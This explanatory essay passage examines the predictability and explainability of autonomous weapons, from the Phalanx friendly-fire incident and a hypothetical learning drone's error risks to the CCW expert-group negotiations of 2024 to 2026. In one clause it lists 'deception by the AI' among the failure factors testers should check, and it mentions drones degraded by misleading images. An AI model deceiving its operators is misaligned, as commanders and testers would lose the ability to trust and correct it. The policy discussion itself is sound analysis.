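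The missile-defence gun selects targets on its own, faster than a sailor could, but its crew can predict fairly well what it will fire at. It works close to the ship, at sea, only while the crew expects an attack, and few harmless objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile. Even so, in February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, which the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy. Some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*. The chaff had met the gun's targeting rules, which had not changed. If a crew left the same gun on automatic for a month beside a civilian airport, its effects would be far harder to foresee, even though its program and autonomy would be the same.

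The learning drone adds a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose tests show that its network mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, and that these mistakes are independent. On a flight over a desert where it sees five civilian trucks, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. Over a motorway with 2,000 civilian trucks, the chance is 86 per cent. A commander can estimate both risks and choose the desert.

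These estimates depend on the error rate staying at one in 1,000. If it rises to one in 50 after the drone learns from a week of misleading images, the risk over the desert becomes nearly 10 per cent, and the commander may not know. Restricting time and area gives the drone fewer chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't show how likely a mistake is each time.

A frozen network can have the same problem if the weather or the enemy's camouflage differs from that in its training data. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and criticizes policymakers and researchers for rarely distinguishing these weapons from conventional autonomous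 ones.

As with Wood and Rebera's threat-detection program, a person checking the drone's suggestions might catch some mistakes before anyone fired, but the network would still make just as many. In this example, autonomy affects whether a mistake becomes an attack, time and area affect how many mistakes are likely, and learning affects how well anyone can estimate how often mistakes happen. A rule restricting only autonomy would not cover the mine, nor would one restricting only learning cover the gun beside the airport.

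### How much explanation commanders need

The ICRC wants a weapon's effects to be explainable as well as predictable. Nathan Wood, in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), argues that people expect too much from explanation. His argument takes three kinds of weapon in turn:

- Many autonomous weapons, now and in the near future, contain no AI, so demands for explainable AI are irrelevant to them.
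- Most military systems that do contain AI use fairly simple kinds, which engineers can explain without much trouble.
- In weapons with truly opaque AI, explanations mainly help the people who design and repair the system. They are much less useful to the soldiers who deploy it.

Wood thinks good teamwork between soldiers and machines matters more. Soldiers need to learn what a weapon does well and where it fails, and an explanation of how it works may not teach them that. He also fears that explanations could make soldiers expect fewer mistakes than they should. An experiment by Schuff and colleagues with restaurant reviews gives some support to this fear, because one form of explanation made a program feel more predictable than another did but did not measurably improve people's predictions.

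The claim that most military AI is simple will become less true as armies install large trained networks. Wood's point about soldiers should hold for longer, but investigators and lawyers also need explanations. If the learning drone destroys an ambulance, its operator may need to know only that it must not fly again, but an investigator has to find out whether the network, its training data or the operator's instructions were at fault. Wood does not oppose explainable AI, so he could accept this.

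William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, puts more weight on explanation. In *AI, the Box, and the Black*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2026, he asks whether military AI whose outputs nobody can explain can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets, and whether good test results are enough to justify using it. He is concerned that a system may have reached the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

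Testing on more varied cases would reduce this risk. If a network has learned to recognise military trucks by the mud on them, testers can show it clean military trucks and muddy civilian ones. But they first have to suspect that the network relies on mud, and an explanation of the network might suggest this. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI. Testers could check every item on such a list but never be sure that it was complete.

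Boothby also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. He accepts it but says that people can usually identify and learn from a human error, while the cause of an AI system's error may stay hidden. If two weapons have the same error rate, this gives commanders a reason to prefer the explainable one. It doesn't settle what they should do if the opaque weapon kills fewer civilians.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. On a scale of zero to ten, a system that helps decide whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and systems for other uses of force would generally need a high score. States would set the thresholds, and testers would measure each system against them. Commanders could then normally assume that a weapon their government had issued was lawful within its stated limits. The scale depends on accurate measurements, but he does not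 provide a method for making them.

One of his questions is about systems that only advise. If a commander relies on an unexplained recommendation, the lack of explanation may taint the decision, even though the system has almost no autonomy. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would leave this problem to other rules.

### The UN talks

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement under the CCW. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the description the group adopted on 4 September 2026. That description covers any set of weapons and other technology that can together, without an operator stepping in, identify, select and attack a target with deadly results.

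The description mentions neither learning nor surprise, so unlike Sparrow's definition or China's 2018 description, it leaves open whether autonomous weapons are hard to predict. A government could accept it and still argue that its own weapons are highly predictable.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, he added that a system that chooses its own targets from within a class is not excluded. On this reading, the description covers the learning drone and probably also a missile-defence gun that could select and shoot down a crewed aircraft. The mine is a harder case, because a device that reacts to weight may not identify or select anything.

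Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the components that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. People may therefore be unable to say in advance which combination of components counts as the weapon, let alone predict what it will do. That would complicate the legal reviews that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons.

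Delegates repeatedly changed the passage on predictability and explanation. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the elements of an early draft. In January 2026, some participants noticed that language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. All four were in the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC urged states to preserve.

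On 2 September, Russia's delegate objected that nobody had made clear what these concepts meant or how states would apply them. At a later session, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate wanted weapons to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable for human judgment and compliance with the law. Britain's delegate also proposed "sufficiently", and said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine's delegate defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", saying that any responsible user of a weapon would want them.

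The chair's revised draft of 3 September explained the concepts further but weakened one of them. According to another United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability. The chair also replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand a weapon with a requirement to ensure that they *can* understand it. According to the United Nations record of that morning, he said he did so because understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

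The experts adopted their report by consensus the next day. When the chair presented it the following week, he said its measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, also records Austria's regret that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it did not reflect all the group's progress.

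On 21 November 2026 the CCW's member states agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

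The drafters could answer Russia's objection by specifying what must be predictable, to whom, and for how long. For the learning drone, a rule might require that the operator can estimate, from tests of the version that will fly, the risk to civilians in a named area during one flight. If the drone learned between flights, someone would have to test it again before the next one.
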